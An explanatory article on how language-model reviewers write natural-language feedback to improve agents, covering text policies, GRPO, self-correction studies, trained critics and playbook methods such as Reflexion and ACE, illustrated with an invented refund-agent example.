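# Natural-language feedback from language models for training and steering agents

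## What is natural-language feedback from a model, and where does it go?

Natural-language feedback from a language model is text that describes what was right or wrong in an attempt at a task and what to change. The attempt may be the model's own or another model's. Researchers use this feedback mainly to improve *agents*, which are language models that complete a task over several steps, for example by calling tools such as a database search or a payment system. The usual alternative is a numerical score for the result, and much of the research is about what written feedback adds to that score and what new errors it introduces.

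A *rollout* is one run of an agent on a task. Its *trajectory* is the full record of that run: instructions, messages, actions, tool outputs and result. The *reviewer* is the model that reads the trajectory and writes feedback on it. Papers also call it a critic, reflector or feedback provider. It can be a separate model or the agent's own model with a different prompt.

The feedback is meant to change the agent's *policy*, its way of choosing the next output. The model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and the text in the prompt together determine the policy. Developers can edit much of that text without changing the weights. The editable instructions, rules and notes make up the agent's *text policy*.

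### An invented example: the late refund

In this invented example, an online shop uses an agent to answer its customers. The agent's instructions include the shop's rule that refunds end 30 days after purchase. On 4 June the agent produces a trajectory of six steps:

1. A customer writes that she no longer wants her headphones, gives the order number and asks for her money back.
2. The agent calls the order-lookup tool with that number.
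3. The tool returns the order record: headphones, 80 euros, purchase date 2 March.
4. The agent calls the refund tool for 80 euros.
5. The refund tool confirms the payment.
6. The agent writes to the customer that the money is on its way.

The purchase was 94 days old, so the shop owed her nothing. A checking program compares the shop's records with the correct end state, finds a payment that should not exist and gives the attempt a reward of 0. A reviewer reads the same trajectory and writes two sentences:

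> At step 4 the agent paid the refund without checking the purchase date in the order record. The purchase was 94 days old, outside the 30-day limit. Before calling the refund tool, count the days since purchase. If there are more than 30, decline the refund and explain the rule.

### Learning from a number

The 0 in the example is a *scalar reward*, a single number that scores an attempt. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the outputs in high-scoring attempts more probable.

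One widely used algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model attempts the same task several times; the DeepSeekMath team sampled 64 answers per question. GRPO then converts the reward $r_i$ of each attempt into an *advantage*, which measures how far the attempt did better or worse than the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

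Here $G$ is the number of attempts and std is the standard deviation. Suppose the refund agent makes eight attempts and correctly declines in two of them. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. In the basic version of GRPO, every token (word or word fragment) that the agent wrote in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. In a failed attempt, the correct order lookup at step 2 therefore gets the same penalty as the payment at step 4, and the two can be distinguished only by comparing many attempts. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), practitioners often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than related methods because each attempt's advantage depends on the other attempts.

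If all eight attempts fail, for example because the agent always pays late refunds, every reward is zero. Each reward then equals the mean, so every advantage is also zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that the rewards in this case supply no gradient, meaning no direction in which to move the weights.

The underlying difficulty is *credit assignment*, working out which step of a trajectory caused its success or failure. This gets harder as trajectories get longer. *From Agent Failures to Text Policies* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) explains that an early mistake changes every state that follows, so the failure at the end is not enough to identify which action to change.

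### The loop in three formulas

Ray and Goyal write the feedback loop for an agent with frozen weights in three steps (with $g$ here for the feedback):

$$\tau \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$$

$$g = D(\tau, R(\tau))$$

$$x' = U(x, g)$$

In the first line, the agent with weights $\theta$ and text $x$ produces a trajectory $\tau$. The sign $\sim$ means that the trajectory is sampled, so the same agent may act differently on the next run. In the second line, the reviewer's diagnosis $D$ takes the trajectory and its reward $R(\tau)$ and produces feedback $g$. In the third line, an update $U$ combines the old text with the feedback to produce new text $x'$. For the refund agent, $x$ is the original instruction sheet, $\tau$ is the six steps, $R(\tau)$ is 0, $g$ is the two sentences of feedback, and $x'$ is the sheet with a line added.

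To test whether $x'$ is better than $x$, Ray and Goyal freeze the new text and evaluate it on a *held-out set*, tasks kept from both the agent and the reviewer during the improvement. They also break the loop into four questions: whether the agent can follow a useful rule, whether the trajectory shows which decision mattered, whether the learner can turn that evidence into a reusable rule, and whether validation can keep the helpful rules and reject the harmful ones. If the answer to any of these is no, the loop fails.

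When developers update the weights, the first two lines stand and the third becomes

$$\theta' = V(\theta, x, \tau, g)$$

where $V$ stands for some training procedure and the text $x$ stays as it was. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the case in which $V$ receives the reward and never the feedback. The change matters most once the agent is in use. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, define the goal as good performance on the first attempt, from the original prompt alone, with feedback available only during training. Reaching that goal takes a procedure designed for it. When they applied standard reinforcement learning to whole dialogues of attempt, feedback and revision, the revised answers improved and the first answers gained little.

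### A second attempt, a standing instruction or a weight update

The reviewer's two sentences about the refund can go to three places. The simplest is the prompt for a second attempt at the same task. The developer resets the shop's records to their state before step 1, adds the feedback to the prompt and runs the agent again. This time the agent counts 94 days, declines the refund and explains the rule, and the checking program gives a 1. The feedback was only in that prompt, so the agent that serves the next customer is unchanged. A retry also requires a task that can be repeated, which this one can't be in a live shop, where the 80 euros have already been paid out.

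To apply the lesson to later customers, the developer can store it as a standing instruction that the agent receives at the start of every conversation: before any refund, count the days since purchase, and decline if there are more than 30. The instruction leaves out the headphones and the date of 2 March because they belong to one case. This rewriting is hard because a reusable rule needs a trigger, an action, a scope and an exception, as Ray and Goyal argue, and the learner has to recover all of them from a narrow comparison. For instance, the six steps don't show whether the shop makes an exception for faulty goods. If the reviewer wrongly assumes that it doesn't, the agent will turn away customers with a valid claim.

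Training can put the lesson into the weights. *Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) restores the environment to the moment before the agent's first mistake, appends a corrective text to the prompt and lets the agent continue. If a checking program confirms that the continuation completes the task, the method adds it to the training data and deletes the corrective text from the input. A training example for the refund agent would consist of steps 1 to 3 followed by a refusal. After training on enough such examples, the agent should refuse late refunds without extra instruction. The lesson then takes up no room in the prompt, but a developer who later finds it mistaken cannot delete it like a line of text.

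### Why words can carry more than a number

The reward of 0 conveys at most one bit of information, that the attempt failed. A full demonstration, in which someone writes out how to handle the case correctly, conveys far more but takes much more work to produce. Song and colleagues place text feedback between the two. It can locate an error, name a violated constraint or suggest a fix. The two-sentence refund feedback does all three by pointing to step 4, citing the 30-day limit and recommending a count of the days.

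*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) works out how large the advantage can be in an idealised case. A learner must find a hidden chain of $L$ correct reasoning steps, choosing each from $|S|$ candidates. The paper measures difficulty by the transfer eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest series of attempts in which each attempt's reward can still be uncertain after feedback on the earlier ones. The table gives the dimension's order of growth for four kinds of feedback. The last column evaluates it for $|S| = 10$ and $L = 6$, ignoring constant factors.

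| Feedback after each attempt | Order of growth | With $\lvert S\rvert = 10$, $L = 6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are correct (the reward) | $\lvert S\rvert^L$ | 1,000,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | $\lvert S\rvert \cdot L$ | 60 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | $L$ | 6 |
| All the correct steps | constant | 1 |

With only the reward, the learner has to try whole chains until one succeeds. If it knows the position of the first error, it can work out the chain one position at a time, trying at most ten candidates for each. With a correction, it doesn't have to search at all, however many candidates there are.

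These figures depend on strong conditions. The learner must be able to interpret the feedback, meaning it can check whether the feedback is consistent with a proposed explanation of the task. The feedback must also be unbiased, meaning that on average the true explanation fits it at least as well as any false one. Xu and colleagues show that random text makes their measure infinite. Their model also treats the whole chain as a single action in an environment whose state doesn't change, which is much simpler than the shop, where step 4 moves money.

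Converting verbal feedback into a single score causes problems. Real comments are often mixed. For example, one might praise a courteous message but criticize the payment. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) argues that any score for such a comment may be arbitrary. It also notes that scores are hard to keep on one scale across tasks, because it is much easier to succeed on a simple mathematics problem than on a hard coding task. A model trained on both will get an unbalanced signal.

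### How feedback can be wrong

A reward from a reliable checking program carries little information but is unlikely to be wrong. Natural-language feedback is a model's interpretation of events, and it can be fluent, specific and false. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that self-criticism works worse when the critic shares the blind spots of the model that produced the answer. Accurate evidence from tools helps, but the reviewer may still name the wrong cause for a real error. A model trained to revise its work in response to critiques may also learn to follow all of them, even the incorrect ones.

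The reviewer also depends on what the trajectory contains. If the order-lookup tool had malfunctioned and returned 28 May as the purchase date, the record would look normal, the refund would look correct, and a reviewer with no other evidence would have no reason to object. Dong and colleagues make this point about methods in which the failed agent writes its own critique, which rarely contradicts a tool output that is well formed but wrong. Visible tool failures, where an error message gives the reviewer something to notice, are fairly common. Of the 177,700 tool outputs they logged across nine public benchmarks, 24,510 (about 14 per cent) were errors.

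Ray and Goyal inspected 32 rules that their system had derived from trajectories. They judged seven to be grounded in the evidence and executable. Nine were plausible but too generic, and the remaining sixteen were shortcuts, wrong in meaning or malformed. The experiments used small models (7 billion parameters) in text-based games, so the proportions are weak evidence about the leading systems of 2026. They still illustrate why a developer should test a rule before adopting it, even if it sounds sensible.

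### From human comments to "verbal reinforcement learning"

Research on learning from written comments predates today's agents. Some studies from 2016 onwards used such comments to rank candidate outputs, and Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, inferred a numerical reward function from people's unrestricted remarks. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, instead had a model revise its summaries in response to human comments, then trained a model on the revisions. In their tests and in the follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), only the largest models available, with 175 billion parameters, could use such comments to any useful degree. Models soon wrote the comments too. Constitutional AI (2022) had a model critique its answers against written principles.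 *Self-Refine* (2023) had one model draft, criticise and revise without any training, and Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, turned an agent's failures into written notes for its next attempt, which they called "verbal" reinforcement.

In September 2026, Tayal and colleagues applied the term much more broadly, to any method in which feedback in words shapes an agent's outputs, its learned policy or the definition of its task. They sort the methods by when the language takes effect. Language used as a *grounding signal* defines the task before the agent acts, as the shop's refund rule does. *Deliberative feedback* guides the agent during the task without changing its weights, and a *learning signal* changes the weights through training. They sort by timing rather than source because the same sentence has different effects depending on when the agent receives it.

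Both the second attempt and the standing instruction count as deliberative feedback in this scheme, although a bad hint spoils one retry, while a bad instruction affects every conversation until someone removes it. The learning-signal category is also broad. It includes methods that train on the full critique and methods that reduce a verbal judgement to a preference for one answer over another, discarding the explanation before the weights change. Tayal and colleagues acknowledge that several methods fit more than one category. For example, *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, by Shi, Chen and colleagues, places a written reflection between a first and a second attempt during training. *Agent-Reflex*, from October 2026, first distils failed and successful trajectories into 1,170 written recovery rules for 557 simulated environments, then trains an 8-billion-parameter model to act on these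 rules without seeing them.

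## What must a reviewing model see and say for its feedback to help?

Whether feedback goes into a prompt or into the weights, the reviewer has to find the decision that caused the result and describe the correction so that the agent can reuse it. The refund example is an easy case because it has six steps and one mistake, and the damage happens at the same step as the mistake.

### Finding the decision that mattered

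In longer trajectories, the damage from a mistake often appears later. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a simulated online shop. A customer asks for a couple of exchanges. The agent finds a replacement for her vacuum cleaner, gets her consent and calls the tool that modifies the order. The call succeeds, but the shop's guidelines allow this modification only once, so the call for her next item will fail. Before making that first call, the agent should have asked whether she wanted to change anything else.

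A reviewer that saw only the last few steps would see a rejected tool call and might suggest different inputs for it. To find the cause, it needs the customer's opening request, the guideline and the order of the two calls.

Researchers can also create evidence that a single trajectory doesn't contain by restoring the environment to one state, trying two actions from there and comparing the results. For the refund agent, they would return to the end of step 3, then have the agent pay the refund in one run and decline it in the other. The payment earns a 0 and the refusal a 1. The two runs are identical before step 4, so the earlier steps can't explain the difference.

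Even this comparison doesn't explain the scores. The same two scores would result if the shop never refunded headphones, or if it refused refunds to every customer who had simply changed her mind. The reviewer still has to connect the refusal to the 30-day limit in the instructions.

### Turning one case into a rule

Of the four parts that Ray and Goyal ask for in a reusable rule, the trigger is the situation that should bring the rule to bear, and the action is what the agent should then do. The scope is the class of cases that the rule covers. Exceptions are cases within that class that need different treatment. A good rule for the refund agent could read:

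> When a customer asks for a refund on any product, find the purchase date in the order record and count the days since then before calling the refund tool. If more than 30 days have passed, decline and explain the rule. If the customer reports a fault, follow the shop's instructions on faulty goods instead.

The trigger is the refund request, the action is to count and then act on the result, and the words "any product" set the scope. The last sentence leaves faulty goods, which the trajectory doesn't cover, to the shop's own instructions.

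A bad version might be "Always check the order before you pay a refund." The failed agent already did that at step 2, so this sensible-sounding rule would change nothing.

Ray and Goyal audited the 32 rules their models wrote and sorted such faults into four kinds. The table pairs each kind with an invented refund rule.

| Label in the audit | Criterion | Refund rule of this kind | Rules out of 32 |
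|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded strategy | Clear trigger, executable action, and a relation that should hold across similar tasks | The three-sentence rule above | 7 |
| Generic heuristic | Plausible, but redundant or too vague to determine the next action | Always check the order before you pay a refund. | 9 |
| Instance shortcut | Depends on a detail of one case | Decline refunds on headphones bought on 2 March. | 5 |
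| Semantic error | Wrong goal or wrong cause | Decline if the customer has only changed her mind. | 9 |
| Malformed | Condition and action conflict, or the rule is an unconditional script | Look up the order, decline the refund, say goodbye. | 2 |

The models mostly produced the required format, with only two malformed rules, but they had more trouble with the content. One person assigned the labels and knew which kind of evidence had produced each rule, so the counts are approximate.

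### Agents can follow good rules that small reviewers fail to write

The experiments behind this audit tested separately whether an agent can follow a good rule and whether a model can derive one from experience. The agents were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, both with frozen weights. The main benchmark was TextWorldExpress, which has eight families of text games, including arithmetic, sorting and Simon Says. The table gives the changes in success rate for both models and all eight families combined. "Fixed prompt" means the original instructions with no added rule.

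| Source of the rules | Compared with | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Fixed prompt | +5.00 | 1.88 to 9.38 |
| Step-by-step traces | Summaries | +3.75 | 0.00 to 8.12 |
| Step-by-step traces | Fixed prompt | −1.88 | −5.62 to 1.88 |
| Two actions from the same state | Full retries | +0.31 | 0.00 to 0.94 |
| Two actions from the same state | Fixed prompt | −1.25 | −3.75 to 0.00 |
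| GEPA search | Fixed prompt | +1.25 | −3.13 to 5.63 |

The rows come from separate studies with their own test games, so they don't form a ranking.

For the first row, people wrote one rule of 15 to 38 words for each family. Success rose from 15.63 to 20.63 per cent, and the agents needed 2.64 fewer turns on average. Success rose by 15 points in the coin game, 10 in sorting and not at all in three of the families, although 20 episodes per family are too few for precise figures. The rule writers also labelled the games by family, which a learner would have to work out for itself. This row shows that useful text exists and that these agents can follow it.

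Ray and Goyal tested whether a model could write such text by giving it three trajectories per family and asking for one rule of at most 80 words. In one condition, the model saw a summary consisting of the final outcome and the last 12 actions. In the other, it saw every observation, action and reward, with up to 20 of the actions available at each step. Rules written from summaries lowered success from 16.88 per cent with the fixed prompt to 11.25 per cent. Rules written from full traces recovered most of that loss, with 15.00 per cent success, but did not improve on the fixed prompt.

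In the Simon Says game, Qwen invented a connection between actions involving fruit when it saw only a summary, but with the full trace it wrote a rule that responded to the words "Simon says", as the game requires. Mistral generalised badly even with a full trace. Its rule for the coin game was to take a coin whenever there was an open door to the south, even when no coin was visible.

Ray and Goyal compared pairs of actions from the same state to try to improve credit assignment. They used 102 extra rollouts for this and gave a control method the same number of complete retries. They found 19 pairs of actions with different outcomes, which led to seven valid rules. A selection step then tested each rule on eight development games and accepted three of them. One accepted rule, for the coin game, cut success from 5 games in 20 to 1 in 20. The selection step also rejected an arithmetic rule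 that later raised success from 1 in 20 to 2 in 20. A single extra success could easily be chance, but the loss in the coin game is harder to dismiss, and eight development games were too few to catch it.

GEPA rewrites a prompt over several rounds and keeps the candidates that do well on development tasks. After a search of 642 rollouts, it reached 20.00 per cent, compared with 18.75 for the fixed prompt. Qwen's score fell by 1.25 points and Mistral's rose by 3.75, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the search helped.

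In the experiments with learned rules, the model that wrote the rules was no stronger than the agent that followed them. Seven valid rules are also too few to judge the same-state comparison with much confidence. The researchers shortened the observations at 22 per cent of the steps to fit the traces into the prompt. They describe their intervals as exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons. This evidence makes an advantage of traces over summaries plausible, though the interval for that advantage reaches down to zero. It is still unknown how a much stronger reviewer would do with the same traces.

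### Where the reviewer gets its information

A complete trace helps only if the reviewer can identify what the agent did correctly and incorrectly. The reviewer may have a test result to judge by, or it may be a stronger model than the agent. Otherwise, it must rely on what the agent's own model already contains.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, measured how much a test result contributes. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer and then answered again. In one condition, an answer key stopped the process as soon as the answer was correct. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives GPT-3.5's accuracy on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA).

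| Condition | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 75.9% | 75.8% |
| Revision with the answer key | 84.3% | 89.7% |
| Two rounds of revision without it | 74.7% | 41.8% |

GPT-4's accuracy on the mathematics problems also fell without the key, from 95.5 to 89.0 per cent. The key only kept the models from revising correct answers, without explaining their errors, but that was enough to turn a loss in accuracy into a gain. Huang and colleagues found that several earlier reports of successful self-correction, including *Reflexion*, had relied on such answer keys.

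One objection is that anyone who has the correct answer doesn't need a model to find it. This is a strong objection for mathematics problems but a weaker one for many agent tasks. A programmer can write tests without writing the program, and a shop's checking program can detect a wrong payment without being able to talk to customers. In such cases, the reviewer can legitimately use the result of the check.

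The same paper identified two other ways to overestimate how much feedback helps. One is to compare a method that uses many model responses with a single answer. Several copies of a model debating the mathematics problems reached 83.0 per cent with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2 per cent. The other is to put useful instructions in the feedback prompt but leave them out of the first prompt. On a constrained writing task from *Self-Refine*, answers to a first prompt that included all the instructions scored 81.8, and revising them lowered the score to 75.1.

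Later research has found more success with unaided correction. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of correction methods, reports gains both with and without outside information, though the gains were steadier with it. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted errors into models' chains of reasoning and found that even models without special training in reasoning could recover. Inserted errors may be easier for a model to notice than its own, however.

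The most informative recent results come from separating tasks by how easily a model can check an answer. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models review their own answers. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which is hard but easy to check by substitution. All five models improved on this task. Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 34.6 to 65.0 per cent, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 75.6 to 93.6. The review turned a correct answer into a wrong one on at most 2.1 per cent of the problems.

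On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, Haiku corrected a wrong answer on 12.75 per cent of the questions and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 13.25 per cent, so its accuracy fell slightly. In Codenames, a word-association game in which many clues are defensible, it replaced its first clue in about 99 per cent of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

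The general claim in the 2023 paper's title no longer holds, but the paper's explanation still does. Revision goes wrong when the model can't judge its own answer. Stav and colleagues didn't compare the second look with a majority vote over an equal number of answers, so some of the newer gain may come from extra computation. They tested single answers and word games, but not long trajectories with tools. For the refund agent, their results suggest that the model could catch the late refund unaided, because the record contains both the date and the 30-day limit. It could not establish from the record alone whether a customer's headphones were really broken.

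In agent tasks, a small model has done worse when it criticised its own actions without help. In *The Lighthouse of Language*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3-8B in simulations of online shopping, school science experiments and Minecraft crafting. Its average score was 12.65 without critiques, 10.19 when it criticised its own proposed actions and 32.28 with critiques from GPT-4o, a much stronger model. After fine-tuning on expert trajectories, it scored 51.66 without critiques, 34.13 with its own and 54.04 with GPT-4o's. The stronger model's critiques therefore helped much less once the agent was competent.

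### Training the reviewer

A developer without a suitable reviewer can train one. Early examples gave the reviewer a narrow job. *Retroformer* (2023) trained only the reviewer, by reinforcement learning, and used its notes to guide repeated attempts at the same task. Language Feedback Models (2024) learned from a larger model's comments to recognise productive actions in a trajectory. The agent then learned to imitate those actions.

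**Learning from a stronger critic.** In Critique-Guided Improvement (Yang et al., NeurIPS 2025), the agent proposes five actions at each step. For each action, the reviewer comments on whether it contributes to the task, whether the environment allows it and whether it wastes steps. The reviewer also grades the action from "Excellent" to "Very Poor" and suggests a revision. The agent reads these critiques and then writes the action it will take.

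To create training examples, the researchers gave GPT-4 an expert's trajectory for each task and had it write critiques. They kept the critiques only if the agent went on to succeed. They then trained Llama-3-8B to write such critiques without seeing the expert's trajectory. With Llama-3-8B as the reviewer, the original agent's average score rose from 12.65 to 61.44, almost twice its score with GPT-4o as the reviewer. With a trained scorer that rated actions numerically, the agent averaged only 23.64.

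The 8-billion-parameter reviewer had an advantage over GPT-4o because its training examples came from a critic that could see how an expert had solved the task. Part of the gain therefore reflects knowledge of these environments, not just any general skill in criticism. The paper also describes 350 of the training simulations as coming from the test set of ScienceWorld, the science environment. If any of them overlap with the 200 evaluation tasks, the ScienceWorld scores are too high, and ScienceWorld accounts for much of the improvement. With the fine-tuned agent, the reviewer raised scores by 23 points in ScienceWorld and 10 in the Minecraft environment, and lowered them by a little over one in the shopping environment.

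A good reviewer also did not guarantee that the agent would use its advice. With the trained reviewer, the fine-tuned agent scored 62.21, hardly more than the original agent with the same help. Yang and colleagues therefore trained the agent on examples that paired a critique with the improved action that followed. After three rounds, the agent and reviewer together averaged 74.20, compared with 58.21 for an agent trained repeatedly on its own successful trajectories. The latter had no reviewer at test time, so the comparison favours the pair. In a more direct test, removing the critique-and-action examples from the first round of training lowered the average from 68.50 to 50.37. Critiques changed the agent's actions most often in the first fifth of a trajectory, when a wrong start is still easy to avoid.

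The method of Hong and colleagues trains the reviewer to predict what an action will lead to, and needs no expert trajectories. It adapts a standard tool of reinforcement learning. A conventional critic estimates the total future reward of an action as a number. Training uses the *Bellman backup*, which compares this estimate with the reward just received plus the critic's own estimate from the next state. The second estimate is better informed because it includes one step of real experience. Repeating this over many steps carries information about the final result back to the decisions that led to it.

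In the language version, both estimates are short texts. For the refund agent, one update at step 4 would work as follows:

1. Before the payment, the model writes a prediction: "The refund will go through and the customer will be satisfied."
2. The agent makes the payment and the refund tool confirms it.
3. From this new state, the model predicts the rest: "The attempt will fail because the purchase was too old."
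4. The model combines the confirmation and the second prediction into one description, with more emphasis on what happens next than on the distant future.
5. Training makes that combined description more probable as the prediction before the payment.

The model at step 3 can give the right warning only if it has already learned what usually follows such a payment. It learns this first at the end of trajectories, where the actual score is available, and then works backwards one step at a time. The score contains no explanation, so the model must infer the reason for it from the instructions and the events it has seen.

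The predictions become feedback when the model judges whether the action was the best one and explains how to improve it. The agent then rewrites its action with this critique in the prompt. The *distillation* step trains the model to give the rewritten action a higher probability from the original prompt, without the critique. A single model does all these jobs under different prompts. For models that write out their reasoning, Hong and colleagues also had to remove references to the critique from that reasoning, since the agent would not have a critique later.

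They trained models of two sizes and tested them on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, and on the game 20 Questions. The table compares the online version of their method with GRPO and PPO, two widely used reinforcement-learning algorithms.

| Model and test | PPO | GRPO | Natural Language Actor-Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, τ-bench retail | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 20 Questions | 17.2% | 18.4% | 26.0% |
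| QwQ-32B, τ-bench retail | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| QwQ-32B, 20 Questions | 24.0% | 25.6% | 32.1% |

The advantage in customer service was much smaller for the larger model. On difficult mathematics problems, where the agent takes only one action and the reviewer has no later steps to predict, the method did about as well as competing methods.

Hong and colleagues also tested how well the critiques alone predicted success. They had another model turn each critique into a probability of success, then compared these probabilities with the results of 100 new trajectories. In the retail tasks, critiques from the untrained model explained 18 per cent of the variation in results, and those from the trained model explained 33 per cent. A numerical critic explained 41 per cent, so it was more accurate than the text.

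The critique was useful because it suggested a correction. In a variant of the method without rewriting, the agent proposed several actions and learned to produce the one with the best critique. The smaller model scored 0.29 on the retail tasks with this variant and 0.42 with the full method. The critique could lead the agent to an action it would rarely have proposed by itself.

The paper also proves that its textual critic can rank actions as a perfect numerical critic would. The proof assumes that combining two descriptions in words has the same effect as adding their values inside the model, which is hard to guarantee in practice. During training, the model gradually lost its ability to follow the prompts for prediction and rewriting, and every run eventually collapsed to a score of zero. The researchers stopped training before that point. Extra penalties for departing from the original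 model prevented the collapse, but longer training brought little improvement.

**Learning to write instructions for new tasks.** In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) trained a reviewer to write standing instructions. The reviewer reads a batch of three or five trajectories and the prompt that produced them, then writes a new prompt. The agent uses the new prompt on tasks it hasn't seen, with one attempt at each. The problem is close to Ray and Goyal's, and the agent and reviewer both start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the models Ray and Goyal used.

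During training, the reviewer writes eight candidate prompts for the same batch of tasks. The frozen agent repeats the batch with each candidate, and GRPO makes the more successful prompts more probable. This reward measures success on tasks the reviewer has already read about, which could encourage shortcuts that work only on those tasks, so the reviewer's instructions ask for a prompt that will help on future tasks. The researchers also tested the reviewer on task types absent from its training, so that it couldn't succeed by memorising a good prompt for each type.

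The tests used ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, and MiniHack, a set of small grid-world games. The trained reviewer beat the untrained one in 11 of 12 comparisons. In a task that required cooling an object and putting it somewhere, for example, the agent succeeded 42.4 per cent of the time with prompts from the untrained reviewer and 49.2 per cent with prompts from the trained one, using batches of three. It succeeded 13.3 per cent of the time with the initial prompt.

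Selection inflates the gains over the initial prompt. In each run, the reviewer wrote ten prompts, and the researchers chose the one that scored best on the same tasks used for the published result, so those tasks were not strictly held out. In a MiniHack game about putting on an item, the initial prompt averaged 24.8 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points between runs. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the best of ten prompts of exactly that quality would average about 33 per cent by luck. The trained reviewer's best prompts averaged 30.0 per cent with batches of three and 34.1 with batches of five, so they show little real improvement over the initial prompt. In the cooling task, luck would produce a best score of only about 20 per cent, far below what either reviewer achieved. The comparison between the two reviewers is fairer because both had ten tries.

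The cooling result also shows that an untrained 7-billion-parameter reviewer can sometimes write useful instructions, though Ray and Goyal's experiments might suggest otherwise. Conditions were more favourable here because the reviewer could rewrite the whole prompt repeatedly, with new trajectories each time, and the agent was missing a simple piece of information. In one prompt, the trained reviewer told the agent to try places like the fridge.

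Shalev and colleagues then used their MiniHack-trained reviewers in ALFWorld. The one trained on batches of five beat the untrained model on four of six task types and raised success at heating an object from 21.9 to 40.6 per cent. The one trained on batches of three did worse than the untrained model on all six. The researchers attribute this to sparse rewards, since every candidate prompt may fail on a small batch of hard tasks, leaving GRPO with nothing to learn from.

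## How can feedback steer an agent whose weights stay fixed?

When an agent's weights are frozen, feedback can change its behaviour only through the text in its prompt. The effect lasts as long as the text stays there. A criticism may stay for one more draft, a few more attempts at the same task, or every later task until a developer deletes it.

### Another attempt at the same task

*Self-Refine* (2023) keeps feedback only until the model finishes its answer. It uses one model with three prompts. The first is for writing an answer, the second for criticizing that answer in specific, practical terms, and the third for writing a new answer based on the request, the previous answer and the criticism. The model repeats the last two steps, with earlier drafts and criticism kept in its context, until it finds nothing more to correct or the loop reaches a fixed limit.

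The original experiments tested GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks, including dialogue, code optimisation and review rewriting. Revised answers scored about 20 percentage points higher on average than first answers. But accuracy in mathematics hardly changed because the model seldom noticed its own errors, which fits what Huang and colleagues found later that year.

*Reflexion*, also from 2023, applies feedback to whole trajectories, as in the refund agent's second attempt. An evaluator, which may be a program or another model, marks the attempt as a failure. A model then reads the trajectory and the verdict and writes a short note on what went wrong and what to try next. The agent restarts the task with the note in its prompt. Each further failure adds another note, but the prompt keeps only the latest few to leave room for the task.

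Shinn and colleagues reported that GPT-4 with this loop solved 91 per cent of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, compared with 80 per cent for GPT-4 alone. The agent wrote its own tests and ran its code against them, so its notes were based on the results of running the code. In question answering, the loop depended on the answer keys that Huang and colleagues criticised. Both sets of results come from 2023 models, so they are a poor guide to how much a retry would help a 2026 model.

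### Lessons for later tasks

An agent working in a live shop can't reset the records and try again, so it has to use what it learned on different customers. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) prepares for this with a practice phase. The agent attempts training tasks, retries its failures as in *Reflexion*, and keeps all the trajectories. A model then compares failed and successful attempts at the same task, and looks for common features among successes at different tasks. It uses these comparisons to maintain a list of lessons, which it can add to, edit, or vote up or down. A lesson with too many votes against it is removed. On a new task, the agent gets a single attempt, and receives the list and some successful trajectories from similar tasks to guide it.

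Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, usually shortened to ACE, turn such a list into a long "playbook" with careful bookkeeping. They divide the work among three roles. The *generator* is the agent, which attempts the task and marks which playbook items helped or misled it. The *reflector* is the reviewer, which reads the trajectory and extracts lessons, over several rounds if necessary. The *curator* turns the lessons into a few new or corrected items. An item for the refund agent might look like this:

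> Item refund-07. Marked helpful 4 times, harmful once. Before calling the refund tool, count the days since purchase.

A program that uses no language model then merges the changes into the playbook. It adds new items, updates the counters of old ones, and removes near-duplicates by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. No model rewrites the whole playbook, because full rewrites tend to lose details.

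The main experiments used DeepSeek-V3.1 in all three roles, so no stronger model supplied the lessons. AppWorld simulates everyday applications, such as email and a file system, which an agent operates by writing code. The finance score is the average of two benchmarks, FiNER (labelling figures in company reports) and Formula (calculating with them). The table gives results after the agent learned from separate training tasks.

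| Method | Reviewer saw correct answers | AppWorld | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | – | 42.4 | 69.1 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Yes | 46.0 | 69.6 |
| GEPA | Yes | 46.4 | 72.5 |
| ACE | Yes | 59.4 | 81.9 |
| ACE | No | 57.2 | 77.1 |

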